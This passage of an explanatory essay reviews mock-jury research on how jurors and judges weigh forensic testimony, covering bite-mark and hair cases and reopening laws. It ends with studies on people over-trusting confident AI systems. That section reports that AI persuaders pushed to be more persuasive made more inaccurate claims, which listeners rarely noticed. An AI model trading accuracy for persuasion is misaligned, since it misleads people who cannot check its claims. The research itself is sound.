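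Three justices dissented, and examiners in Maryland can still testify. Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner’s Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reported that in August 2025 a state appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes. This is a weaker claim than a match but, as with the hair examiners' "consistent with", jurors cannot learn from it how many other sources would also fit.

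### Laws that reopen old convictions

People already in prison gain little from better rules for new trials. Appeals courts often defer to the trial judge or decide that an error did not affect the verdict. Mississippi's highest court twice rejected Kennedy Brewer's challenges to bite-mark testimony from Michael West, the dentist in Jimmie Duncan's case. DNA testing later cleared Brewer.

In 2013 Texas passed a law that lets prisoners challenge a conviction when new scientific evidence contradicts the evidence used at trial. They must show that the jury would probably not have convicted them if it had heard the new evidence. Steven Chaney, whom a Dallas jury had convicted of murder in 1987, used this law. Morgan describes several mistakes in Chaney's case. Dentists wrongly matched a supposed bite mark to him, and the pathologist changed his estimate of the mark's age without recording why.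 A thumbprint at the scene was Chaney's, but the examiner had no valid basis for saying how old it was.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission reviewed Chaney's case before it advised courts in 2016 to stop admitting bite-mark comparison, but it could not order judges to comply. In December 2018 the state's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent.

Oregon's Senate Bill 1515 is narrower. It lets people challenge convictions that relied on bite marks, microscopic hair comparison, or comparison of crime-scene bullets with bullets found in a suspect's possession. KLCC's *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* reports that Robert Lyons was the first person to have a conviction vacated because of the bill. He left jail on 17 July 2026, aged 61, after 37 years in custody.

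Police had arrested Lyons in 1989 for the murder of Lori Stabenow, who was staying at the same hotel in Eugene. She had six bite marks on her body. The forensic dentist police normally used was unavailable, so they used a detective's own dentist, who had no forensic training. The dentist made models of Lyons's teeth and pressed them onto the wounds. Lyons's lawyers argue that this may have made the marks look more like his teeth and probably transferred his saliva to them.

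A defence lawyer at the 1990 trial could have asked about the dentist's training without knowing any science. But the defence knew only that the dentist had made the models and gone to the scene. Lyons's current lawyers say no document or witness revealed that he put the models on the body. If prosecutors withheld that fact, as the lawyers allege, even a good cross-examiner might have missed it.

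The rest of the case against Lyons was circumstantial. Police found his wallet in Stabenow's room, and his DNA was later found on one of her fingernails, but none of her blood was on his clothes or in his room. Lyons said he had gone to her room to apologise for an argument, found her on the floor, assumed she was drunk and put her on the bed. The original charges are still pending, and prosecutors can drop them or try him again without the bite-mark evidence.

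## What sways jurors and judges, and what corrects them

Nobody can tell from a real trial how much a dentist's reputation contributed to the verdict, because the jurors heard only one version of the testimony. Psychologists therefore run mock trials, in which they give volunteers the same case, randomly vary one detail of the expert's testimony, and compare the reactions. If lay people defer to experts because of indirect cues, a more experienced or confident witness should persuade more of them with the same evidence, and learning that nobody has tested the method should make little difference.

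### Experience and scientific testing

Koehler, Saks and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, tested this prediction. They varied whether anyone had scientifically tested the method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the equipment was. Online participants read a case summary of about 700 words, describing either a sexual assault with bite-mark evidence or an attempted murder with fingerprint evidence. In a second experiment, small groups of jurors and jury-eligible adults watched a film of the fingerprint trial and then deliberated.

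An experienced examiner made the evidence seem stronger in both the online experiment and the filmed trials, while the equipment made no difference in either. Online participants also rated evidence as stronger when the method had been scientifically tested, but Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* notes that this did not change their views on guilt. Testing had no clear effect in the filmed trials.

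*Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016), a report to the Justice Department on the wider project, gives the sample sizes for this comparison as 441 people online and 318 in person. Schweitzer found that experience did not directly influence verdicts, but it did affect how strong the evidence seemed. In a later experiment with 241 people online and 250 in person, scientific testing again had no effect.

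These results fit the deference view fairly well, but jurors did not ignore testing completely. Schweitzer found that they gave more weight to an expert's experience when someone had validated the method. This is sensible, because years of practice mean more in a method that works. Many people already trust fingerprints, so one remark about missing tests may not have changed their minds. They might react differently to an unfamiliar method.

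The researchers varied the examiner's training, casework and court appearances together, so they could not tell which impressed jurors. They also argued that experience is a poor guide to a forensic examiner's accuracy.

### Degrees and clear explanations

Academic credentials seem to matter less. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three online experiments with 464, 651 and 738 participants. Everyone read about a murder case, based on a real one, in which an expert matched the defendant's DNA to traces on the victim's car door handle. The expert had either a PhD or a bachelor's degree in molecular biology.

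Participants rated the expert with the PhD as more knowledgeable in all three experiments, but the degree accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in their ratings. It had no significant effect on verdicts. Participants voted guilty somewhat more often when the expert had personally handled the evidence in the first experiment, but not in the second. The expert's gender had no effect on verdicts in either experiment that varied it.

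Verdicts were more closely related to how satisfying participants found the explanation. For each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale, the odds of a guilty vote were 1.9 times as high in the first experiment, 1.5 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third. However, participants gave their verdict before they rated the explanation, so voting guilty may have made them more satisfied with an expert who supported that vote.

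The third experiment dealt with part of this problem by comparing two versions of the testimony, one clear and confident and the other hesitant and muddled, that gave the same conclusion and reasons. The clear version made the expert seem more knowledgeable but had no significant overall effect on verdicts. The contrast may have been too weak, since even the muddled version scored 5.67 out of 7 for satisfaction, against 6.06 for the clear one.

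Research on technical language is also inconclusive. According to Gittings and colleagues, the few experiments that varied the complexity of an expert's language found no consistent preference for simpler testimony. Other research suggests that jurors rely more on credentials when the science is harder to follow, as the deference view would predict. But DNA from a door handle is a fairly technical subject, and the expert's PhD still did not change verdicts.

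### Confidence and the word "match"

The expert's confidence had a much larger effect in another of Schweitzer's experiments, with 222 people online and 308 in person. The expert said either that the defendant was definitely the source of the mark or only that the mark was "consistent" with him. Jurors who heard the more certain expert were over three times as likely to vote guilty before deliberation.

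This comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence, because the two experts made different claims. A juror who believed both equally should still convict more often after hearing "definitely". To measure the effect of confidence alone, researchers have to keep the conclusion the same and change only how emphatically the expert states it.

Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, came closer to doing this. They recruited 1,252 people online, mostly from the United States and India, and gave them a short description of a robbery by a masked man. Most participants also read one of 15 versions of a fingerprint examiner's testimony, many of them based on real transcripts or professional guidelines. Participants rated how likely the defendant was to be the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), and how likely he was to have left fingerprints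 at the scene. The table shows the average ratings for seven of the 16 groups.

| What participants read | Defendant is the robber (1 to 7) | Defendant left fingerprints at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint testimony | 3.16 | Not asked |
| The print matched the defendant's | 4.54 | 64 percent |
| The print was his, and the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint is one in 10 to the 86th power | 4.57 | 67 percent |
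| The print was his, but it could have come from someone else | 3.50 | 49 percent |
| The examiner could not exclude him | 3.56 | 50 percent |
| The comparison was inconclusive | 3.03 | 38 percent |
| The print came from someone else | 3.06 | 42 percent |

The extravagant number added almost nothing to a plain match. Across all versions, plain matches averaged 4.38 on the seven-point scale and emphatic ones 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were similar among American participants alone.

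If jurors react to hair testimony in the same way, the claim of one chance in 10 million at Santae Tribble's trial may have added little to the statement that the hair matched. The Justice Department's ban on such claims would then leave most of the testimony's persuasive effect in place, because its examiners are still allowed to report an identification.

Hair testimony may work differently. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks (2009), in *The Testimony of Forensic Identification Science*, had participants read about a murder case that depended on a microscopic hair comparison. Descriptions such as "match" hurt the defendant more than numerical testimony did. When the expert gave numbers, participants saw the defendant as more culpable if the expert also stated an explicit conclusion about whose hair it was.

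The second result is better evidence of deference than the comparison between "definitely" and "consistent". The participants already had the expert's numbers, and the hair evidence was the same, so the extra weight came from the expert's opinion, although some participants may have needed help interpreting the numbers.

Cautious wording can also mislead. Garrett and Mitchell describe a 2008 experiment by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks in which a dentist's bite-mark testimony was more persuasive when he said "matched" or "consistent with" than when he said "probable" or "reasonable scientific certainty", two phrases that experts regard as stronger claims. A dentist who chose "consistent with" out of caution could therefore have been more persuasive than he intended. In a 2011 study of shoeprints, however, Koehler found no difference between a plain identification and a match expressed as a statistic.

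For firearms testimony, only one kind of cautious wording seems to affect verdicts. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, found that mock jurors were significantly less likely to vote guilty if the examiner said only that he could not exclude the defendant's gun. Other limits judges might place on an examiner's conclusion did not have this effect. The Maryland appeals court that approved "could not be excluded" in 2025 may have chosen one of the few restrictions that influence jurors.

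### What jurors already believe

Emphatic testimony may add so little because jurors already trust fingerprints. In Garrett and Mitchell's first study, about 93 percent of participants, and 97 percent of the Americans among them, believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique. Jurors who take uniqueness as proof that fingerprint matching is accurate may see no need to ask how often examiners are wrong.

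Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, found that people also assume examiners are skilled. They told a nationally representative sample of American adults (more than 1,400, according to the University of Virginia School of Law) that a fingerprint examiner had done well, moderately well, badly or very badly on a proficiency test, or told them nothing about tests. Those told nothing gave the testimony about as much weight as those told the examiner was highly proficient.

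Jurors assume that experts are competent, so a prosecutor may not need to present impressive credentials. This could help explain why an expert's PhD or bold claim often makes little difference to verdicts. It also means that a laboratory can withhold poor test results without consequence.

Jurors do not trust every method equally. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 900 participants a robbery case in which either a fingerprint or a voice comparison linked the defendant to the crime. Participants gave the voice comparison less weight. They may have been responding to how familiar the method was, which is not a good measure of accuracy because a new method can be more accurate than an old one.

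### Judges

There is less research on judges. Sophia Gatowski and her colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for a paper published in 2001. Most supported gatekeeping, but only about one in 20 could clearly explain falsifiability (whether a test could prove a claim wrong) or error rates, both of which *Daubert* asks judges to consider. A judge can use an error rate without being able to define the term, but judges who do not understand it are less likely to notice when an expert has no error rate.

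Judges may be harder to sway than jurors. Wachtel (2017), a psychologist, points out that in the 2009 hair research, the word "match" changed judges' estimates of guilt much less than it changed jurors'. Judges may have learned to discount such language because they hear it often, but that does not mean they can tell whether hair comparison works.

Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, argue that judges are usually little better than jurors at recognising unsound science. They suspect that ignorance is only part of the problem, and that some judges are unwilling to follow the evidence when it leads to "unwelcome acquittals". Risinger's comparison of civil and criminal cases supports that suspicion.

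Jurors can treat a judge's decision to admit an expert as an indirect cue to the quality of the evidence. Hans and Saks describe an experiment in which some participants were shown expert evidence as part of a trial and others were shown it outside one. Those who believed a judge had screened the evidence thought it was better and found it more persuasive. A judge who admits a doubtful method, trusting jurors to weigh it for themselves, may therefore make them less likely to doubt it.

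### Admitting that mistakes happen

If jurors trust experts too readily, making them more sceptical helps only when they direct that scepticism at weak evidence. Suppose jurors convict in 60 of 100 cases whether the examiner they hear is accurate or inaccurate. A warning that lowers the number to 40 for both kinds of examiner protects some innocent defendants, but it also lets some guilty ones go. A better remedy would reduce convictions only in cases where the examiner is inaccurate.

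An admission that examiners make mistakes does not clearly meet this standard. In their second study, Garrett and Mitchell gave 689 Americans a similar robbery case, but this time the fingerprint was on the robber's gun. Some read that the examiner had never made a mistake and that the chance of error was "infinitesimal". Others read that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the defendant might not have left the print.

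The average rating of the defendant's likely guilt was 5.41 out of 7 when the examiner dismissed the risk and 4.91 when he admitted it. Without fingerprint evidence, it was 3.30, so the admission removed about a quarter of the fingerprint's effect. It made no significant difference whether the admission came under the prosecutor's questioning or in cross-examination. In the first study, a similar admission removed almost three-quarters of the effect.

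Any honest examiner could make that admission, whether they are wrong one time in six or one time in 600. Jurors who penalise it are therefore penalising honesty rather than inaccuracy, and they would give more weight to an examiner who falsely claimed to be infallible.

The remedy is also unreliable. In Garrett and Mitchell's second study, participants seemed less troubled by the admission if the examiner had first described the standard steps of a fingerprint comparison, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The description contained no information about accuracy, so it could reassure them only by making the work sound careful.

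In Schweitzer's third experiment, by contrast, jurors became less confident in a bite mark but somewhat more confident in a fingerprint when the expert conceded that identifications can be wrong. They were right to favor the fingerprint, since fingerprint comparison is far more accurate. But the experts made the same kind of concession in both cases, so jurors must have relied on what they already believed about the two methods. They would probably also rely on their existing beliefs when a method's good reputation was undeserved.

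### Cross-examination and opposing experts

In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak but admissible testimony. In several experiments, cross-examination had no measurable effect. It did not change individual verdicts in the firearms study by Garrett, Scurich and Crozier. Koehler found that a shoeprint expert was less persuasive if he volunteered a risk of error, but not if the defence lawyer brought it out. In the 2009 hair research, telling participants about the method's limits made no appreciable difference.

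More specific questions seem to work better. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations* (2019), the key prosecution witness was a forensic dentist. Mock jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict if he admitted that his interpretation was subjective. They reacted similarly if he admitted seeing case information that he did not need and that could have biased him.

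The second question helps jurors tell examiners apart, because some have seen such information and others have not. Examiners can protect their credibility by working without it, which gives laboratories a good reason to use blind procedures. But a dentist who knows nothing about the suspect still cannot reliably match teeth to a bruise. If jurors think the blind procedure makes the match reliable, they may trust him too much again.

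*Individual versus group decision making* provides the best evidence that cross-examination can make jurors more discerning. The researchers compared mock jurors' reactions to experts whose studies were of high or low quality. Jurors became better at telling the two apart when a lawyer exposed the flaws in the weaker work, partly because their deliberations were then more productive. The researchers suggested that some earlier studies found no such benefit because they left out deliberation.

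An opposing expert can have a large effect on jurors, but not necessarily the right one. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a Draw*, found that a defence expert can neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. Neutralising bite mark evidence would be an improvement, but jurors could discard good evidence if a well-tested examiner had compared a clear fingerprint. Hans and Saks warn that when experts disagree, jurors may become sceptical of both.

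An opposing expert therefore helps jurors more when he gives them facts they can weigh against the first expert's testimony. Rawson's claim that human teeth are unique would have sounded much weaker to jurors who heard that dental scans had produced matches between different people. If the second expert only contradicts the first with equal confidence, jurors must again choose between them by indirect cues.

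### Error rates and judges' instructions

A stated error rate is more informative than an admission that mistakes happen, because the rate can differ between methods. Garrett, Crozier and Grady gave some of their 900 participants ordinary jury instructions and others instructions that included an error rate. The rate made participants less likely to convict, but only when the examiner had declared a fingerprint match outright.

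Information about error rates did not reduce guilty verdicts when the fingerprint examiner gave a likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the evidence is if the defendant left the print than if someone else did. Nor did it reduce them for the voice comparison, perhaps because participants already doubted that evidence. The mock jurors in the research PCAST cited had greatly underestimated fingerprint errors, so a realistic error rate for fingerprints would probably surprise most people.

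This suggests that error rates can correct excessive trust in a familiar method. But the experiment only compared jurors who were told an error rate with jurors who were not, so it did not establish whether jurors would respond appropriately to different rates. To test that, researchers would have to tell some jurors that examiners are wrong one time in 600 and others that they are wrong one time in six. If both groups reacted the same way, the instruction would only be making jurors more sceptical.

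Jurors might not use the numbers well. Hans and Saks report that people do not adjust enough for laboratory error rates when interpreting a forensic test. *Statistics in the Jury Box* reviews experiments on DNA evidence in which mock jurors, students and jurists generally misjudged how much a match statistic was worth.

The prosecutor's fallacy is a common mistake in which people hear that one person in a million has the DNA profile from the scene and conclude that the chance is only one in a million that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant. In a country of 300 million people, about 300 would have that profile. If the profile were the only evidence, any of them could be the source.

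People can also give the same number too little weight. Hans and Saks note that this can happen when jurors are told how many people would match instead of being given a probability. Hans and Saks still recommend frequencies, tables and charts to make statistics easier to understand. A judge could explain a false positive rate by saying, "Of 600 comparisons between different people's prints, examiners wrongly declared a match in about one."

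### An examiner's own test results

Proficiency test results give jurors information about the examiner who is testifying. Mitchell and Garrett found that people gave less weight to a fingerprint match when the examiner had done worse on a proficiency test, and that this affected their judgements about guilt. Jurors who react this way are distinguishing between examiners by skill, as long as the test is realistic enough to measure it.

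They did not, however, distinguish between examiners who had declared false matches, missed true ones or done both. Missed matches are a problem for an innocent suspect who hopes the laboratory will identify someone else, but they reveal much less than false matches do about whether a declared match is right.

Suppose two examiners each compare 100 pairs of prints from the same person and 100 pairs from different people. The first misses 20 true matches and declares one false match. The second misses one true match and declares 20 false ones. Each has made 21 mistakes in 200 comparisons. If the defendant is one of ten equally plausible people, so that the prior odds against him are 9 to 1, PCAST's formula gives:

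- **First examiner:** BF is 0.80 / 0.01, or 80, and the probability that a declared match is right is 80 / (80 + 9), or about 90 percent.
- **Second examiner:** BF is 0.99 / 0.20, or 4.95, and the probability is 4.95 / (4.95 + 9), or about 35 percent.

A juror who hears only that both examiners scored 89.5 percent would have no reason to trust one more than the other. Mitchell and Garrett's result suggests that listing the types of error may not be enough either, and that someone has to explain why false matches matter more here.

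Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett studied blind proficiency tests in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (2020), using samples of 1,398 and 1,420 Americans. Participants read a trial transcript in which the main evidence was a bite mark or a fingerprint. Depending on the version, the examiner had made no mistakes in the past year's blind tests, had made six, claimed to be highly proficient without proof, or did not mention proficiency.

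In both studies, participants voted to convict less often when the examiner had made six mistakes than with the other examiners. Some participants in the second study also read a cross-examination. It significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record, and had less effect when the record was perfect. A lawyer with a specific fact could therefore focus jurors' doubts on the weaker examiner.

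The effect was limited. Crozier and colleagues found that even the examiner with six mistakes won convictions 65 percent of the time in the first study and 71 percent in the second. The test results changed participants' opinions of the examiner but not of the method. A bite-mark examiner with a perfect score on an easy test might therefore keep the jury's trust. Laboratories could make this worse by disclosing only their good results, so Crozier and colleagues want them to disclose every result.

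### How realistic mock trials are

Most of these participants were reading alone at a computer and knew that their answers would send nobody to prison. Garrett and Mitchell's robbery case was only a few sentences long, with almost no evidence apart from the fingerprint. Real jurors hear witnesses over hours or days. The rest of the evidence may matter much more to them than the expert's degree or choice of words, so small effects in an experiment could disappear in a real trial.

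Schweitzer's filmed trials were more realistic. They lasted 35 to 40 minutes and included opening statements, objections and three witnesses. Groups of six to eight people then deliberated, but the researchers treated a jury as hung if it had not agreed within 30 minutes. Many participants in the first experiment had come to a Phoenix court for jury service, and a jury consultant helped recruit the rest to resemble typical jurors.

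Deliberation changed some of the results. In the experiment on certainty, some jurors also learned of forensic evidence that favoured the defendant. This evidence had little effect before deliberation, but afterwards it mattered nearly as much as the expert's certainty. In the experiment by Koehler and colleagues, deliberation had little effect on how jurors rated the evidence, but it changed the verdicts of almost one juror in five, nearly always from guilty to not guilty. Studies without deliberation may therefore overstate how much a real jury depends on the expert.

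Jurors may also rate an expert differently without changing their verdict. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports that participants recognised stronger expert testimony, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. An expert's experience and academic degrees likewise affected ratings of the expert more clearly than votes to convict.

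Real verdicts offer some reassurance about jurors' abilities. Hans and Saks cite studies that compared jury verdicts in medical malpractice cases with neutral doctors' confidential assessments of the same cases and found that they generally agreed. But malpractice trials often have well-prepared experts on both sides, while criminal defendants seldom have one. Doctors are also a useful check on a jury only because medicine has been tested more thoroughly than bite-mark comparison.

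### How far the experiments support the deference view

The experiments support the claim that jurors accept forensic conclusions without evidence that the method works. Jurors gave more weight to experienced examiners, often ignored missing tests, and assumed examiners were proficient. They also gave extra weight to an expert's conclusion when they already had the numbers behind it.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that impressive credentials or extreme confidence caused the wrongful convictions. In experiments, a PhD did not change verdicts, and extravagant claims added little to a plain fingerprint match. A modest dentist with ordinary qualifications might have been almost as persuasive as a famous one if he declared a match and nobody challenged him effectively. No experiment has tested this on jurors from the 1980s, who may have been more trusting, or less familiar with forensic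 evidence, than people today.

The results also give some support to critics of the courts. Mock jurors could respond sensibly when they learned of an examiner's poor test results or a flaw in a study. Jurors in the bite-mark and hair trials rarely had such information, because nobody had collected it or the lawyers did not present it. Their tendency to defer made them vulnerable to bad testimony, but the experiments do not suggest they would have ignored every good reason to doubt it.

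## Whether people trust confident AI systems in the same way

People who ask an AI system about a symptom or a contract often cannot check the answer, so they have to judge its source by what they can see, as a juror does when listening to a forensic dentist. An AI expert is an AI system whose answers people rely on in a subject where they cannot check them. Much of the research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer almost any question fluently. Most of the experiments study AI advice on its own, so the comparison with jurors is indirect.

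### Confident wording and long explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

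A language model assigns a probability to its answer, which users normally do not see. The researchers extracted these probabilities and compared them with the participants' estimates. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

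Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. This is partly excusable because the researchers chose questions that the models got right only about half the time, and anyone used to better answers from chatbots might have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

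In a second set of experiments, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' estimates followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also increased their trust without helping them spot mistakes, much like a fingerprint examiner's account of the standard steps. Participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with no explanation.

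Wording seems to matter more here than it did for the emphatic claims in Garrett and Mitchell's fingerprint experiments. But Garrett and Mitchell compared those claims with a plain statement of a match, which jurors already took as near certain, while Steyvers and colleagues compared expressions of certainty with expressions of doubt.

An AI system's expressions of doubt can be useful if they reflect how likely it is to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants' own answers did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's, though outside an experiment they could have asked someone else.

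The models in this research are old, and newer ones may deserve more trust. Confident wording does more harm the more often a model is confidently wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65 percent of the answers that expressed certainty. The researchers multiplied reliance rates by each model's rate of confident mistakes to estimate the risk that someone would rely on a wrong answer. That risk was nearly 10 percent for GPT-4o and 40 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The calculation assumes that people rely on confident wrong answers as often as on confident right ones, which is roughly what one would expect from the earlier experiments.

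Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI system was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that an AI system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and that its influence depended on the quality of the explanation. As with jurors, a cue can change how people feel about an expert without changing their decisions.

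### When people reject a confident AI system

Confident AI systems can also fail to persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short personal statements, for example about a car accident or an operation, were true. Half were lies. Beside each statement, participants saw a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from -50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true). They then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers made up the AI verdicts so that they were right 89 percent of the time for one group and 54 percent for the other, and told each group how accurate its system was.

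Participants rated statements an average of 19 points more truthful than the AI system did when it classified them as lies, but only 5 points less truthful when it classified them as true. The more confidently the system classified a statement as a lie, the more participants' ratings differed from its score.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured rejection. Suppose a participant always halves the AI system's score. A score of -10 becomes -5, a gap of 5 points, and a score of -46 becomes -23, a gap of 23 points. The participant seems to reject the confident accusation more, despite agreeing both times that the statement was a lie. But halving would also widen the gap for confident verdicts of truth, and for those the gap did not change significantly with confidence. So people do seem to have been especially reluctant to accept confident accusations.

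That reluctance made participants less accurate. The better AI system ranked a random true statement above a random lie 90 percent of the time, while participants who saw its verdicts did so 76 percent of the time. If they had simply halved every score, the ranking would not have changed, so they must have replaced some good verdicts with worse ones. With the weaker system, participants did no better than the system alone.

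Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and dislike making false accusations. That is probably not the whole explanation, because mock jurors readily accept a fingerprint match, which also points to a guilty person. People may be more willing to overrule an expert about whether someone is lying because they think they are good at detecting lies. Earlier research found that laypeople detect lies no better than chance. Yet participants who knew that the AI system was right 89 percent of the time rated their own performance slightly above the system's, at 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the system is better) to 10 (I am better). Those with a higher opinion of themselves tended to depart further from the system's verdicts.

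*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. Participants who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. Few jurors believe they can compare bullets, so jurors have less reason to resist a firearms examiner's conclusions.

The lie-detection experiment also tested whether people respond differently to different error rates, which the research on jurors and error rates had left open. They did, but only slightly. Participants moved about 22 points away from the accusations of a system hardly better than a coin toss, and 17 points away from those of a system that was right almost nine times in ten.

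There is reason for some caution about these findings. Participants had nothing at stake in their judgments, and the researchers excluded 120 people, mostly for failing attention checks. When they included those people, the interaction between confidence, accuracy and type of verdict was no longer statistically significant.

### Checking an AI system's work

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people catch an AI system's mistakes when they can check its answers. The 12 participants, who all had teaching experience, rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. They then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the system could be wrong, but did not disclose that they had deliberately replaced some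 of its ratings with false ones.

The analysis covered 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the system's original rating. Raters disagreed with these errors 44 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for correct AI ratings, so they did not accept everything but still missed more than half the errors. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point ones. The researchers kept only errors that someone could confirm by watching the video, so people who cannot check an AI expert's answers would probably miss more.

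The raters seldom changed their scores. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI system showed a planted error and 17 percent where it was right. They had already scored every video themselves, so when they noticed that the AI system was wrong, keeping their original score was often the right response. Where the AI system showed a planted error, about one in six of their revisions moved towards it.

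The raters had committed to a judgement before another source could influence it, as FBI fingerprint examiners have done since the Mayfield case. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot has no earlier judgement to return to. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people with access to an AI system checked facts less often and did worse on medical questions.

Keeping one's own score can also preserve a mistake when the AI system is right. One biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. The raters were experienced teachers but lay evaluators on this point, so their agreement was very little evidence that the explanation was correct.

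On the ratings the researchers had not altered, the average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after the raters saw the AI system's comments. Dong and colleagues had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. One researcher had also decided the correct ratings after seeing the AI system's comments, which could favour raters who moved towards the system's assessment. The improvement was smaller when the researchers used the raters' earlier consensus as the standard.

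### How observers judge an expert who uses AI

Patients and jurors may encounter an AI system only through a human expert who uses one. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, and showed them a video of a technician. Across the videos, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or worked while an AI system monitored everything automatically. In half the versions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them. Every scan ended successfully.

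The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier experiment in which 157 people had judged an academic adviser. The human expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of that expert, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the person again, but did not significantly change trust in the AI system or in the two as a team. That is reasonable, since the AI system never made a mistake. The experiment did not test how observers would react if the AI system misled the technician.

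The way the technician used AI also affected ratings of the technician's expertise. The average was 4.61 with the reference book, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI system for help, and 5.71 when the system monitored the scan automatically. Automatic checking may well make a scan safer, but it doesn't make the technician more skilled. Participants seem to have given the technician some credit for the AI system's presence. This did not happen with the academic adviser, so the effect may depend on the job or on how much is at stake.

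In court, such an effect could give a weak examiner extra credibility because a computer had checked the work. The examiner would deserve that credibility only if the computer caught mistakes often enough.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Goldman included an expert's arguments among his five sources of evidence for a novice. Those arguments are much less useful as evidence if the speaker can argue equally well for true and false claims.

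Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each persuader argued for a set position on a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale of agreement.

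In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI system raised it by 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they could say. Their replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is too short for anyone to look up 37 claims.

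Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants hardly noticed falsehoods. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

A good argument is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to be available when the claim is true than when it is false. Its strength as evidence is calculated in the same way as that of a forensic match. Suppose a human expert can argue convincingly for 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. A convincing argument from the expert then has a Bayes factor of 0.80 / 0.40, or 2, and raises the probability of a claim from 50 to 67 percent. If an AI system can argue convincingly for 95 percent of true claims and 90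 percent of false ones, the Bayes factor is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability rises only from 50 to 51 percent. The listener therefore learns less from a convincing argument by the AI system, even though the system is more persuasive.

These numbers are invented and don't show that most AI arguments are false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people, in which 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But attempts to make the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its most persuasive strategy, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

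A model that tries to supply many facts may make more mistakes without listeners penalising it for them. This seems more likely than falsehoods being persuasive in themselves, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

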